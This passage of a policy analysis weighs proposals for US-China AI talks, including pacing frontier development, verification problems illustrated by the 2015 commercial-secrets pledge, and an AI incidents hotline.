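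The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went further, urging officials to use the September talks to explore how the two countries might pace the development of the most advanced AI. It proposed starting with modest steps, such as defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. An actual limit on development would be much harder, because a country that cheated could gain a large advantage and the other might not find out.

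R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts the case for talking but opposes any enforceable limits on American companies, and warns that other countries could use such limits to catch up. It cites two treaties as warnings: the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted the great powers' warships between the world wars, and the convention banning biological weapons. The 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets is a more relevant warning for AI, because outsiders could not reliably tell whether China was keeping it.

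That warning applies to some AI promises more than others. In 2015 China promised to give up something profitable, so it had a constant reason to cheat. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, and each has its own reasons to keep terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. Such promises can be useful even if nobody can verify them, because neither government gives up much by keeping them. A promise to slow down the development of advanced models would be much more like the one in 2015.

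The incident channel is one of the easier promises to make, because a government can report an accident without limiting what its companies build. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) takes the nuclear hotline as its precedent. The email link for cybercrime that followed the 2015 pledge is a more modest precedent, and perhaps closer to what two governments can manage at first. Xiao suggests starting similarly small, with designated contact points in the relevant agencies that could later grow into a full crisis channel. The cybercrime link took almost nine months to set up, so by that standard the AI channel announced in September 2026 is not late yet.
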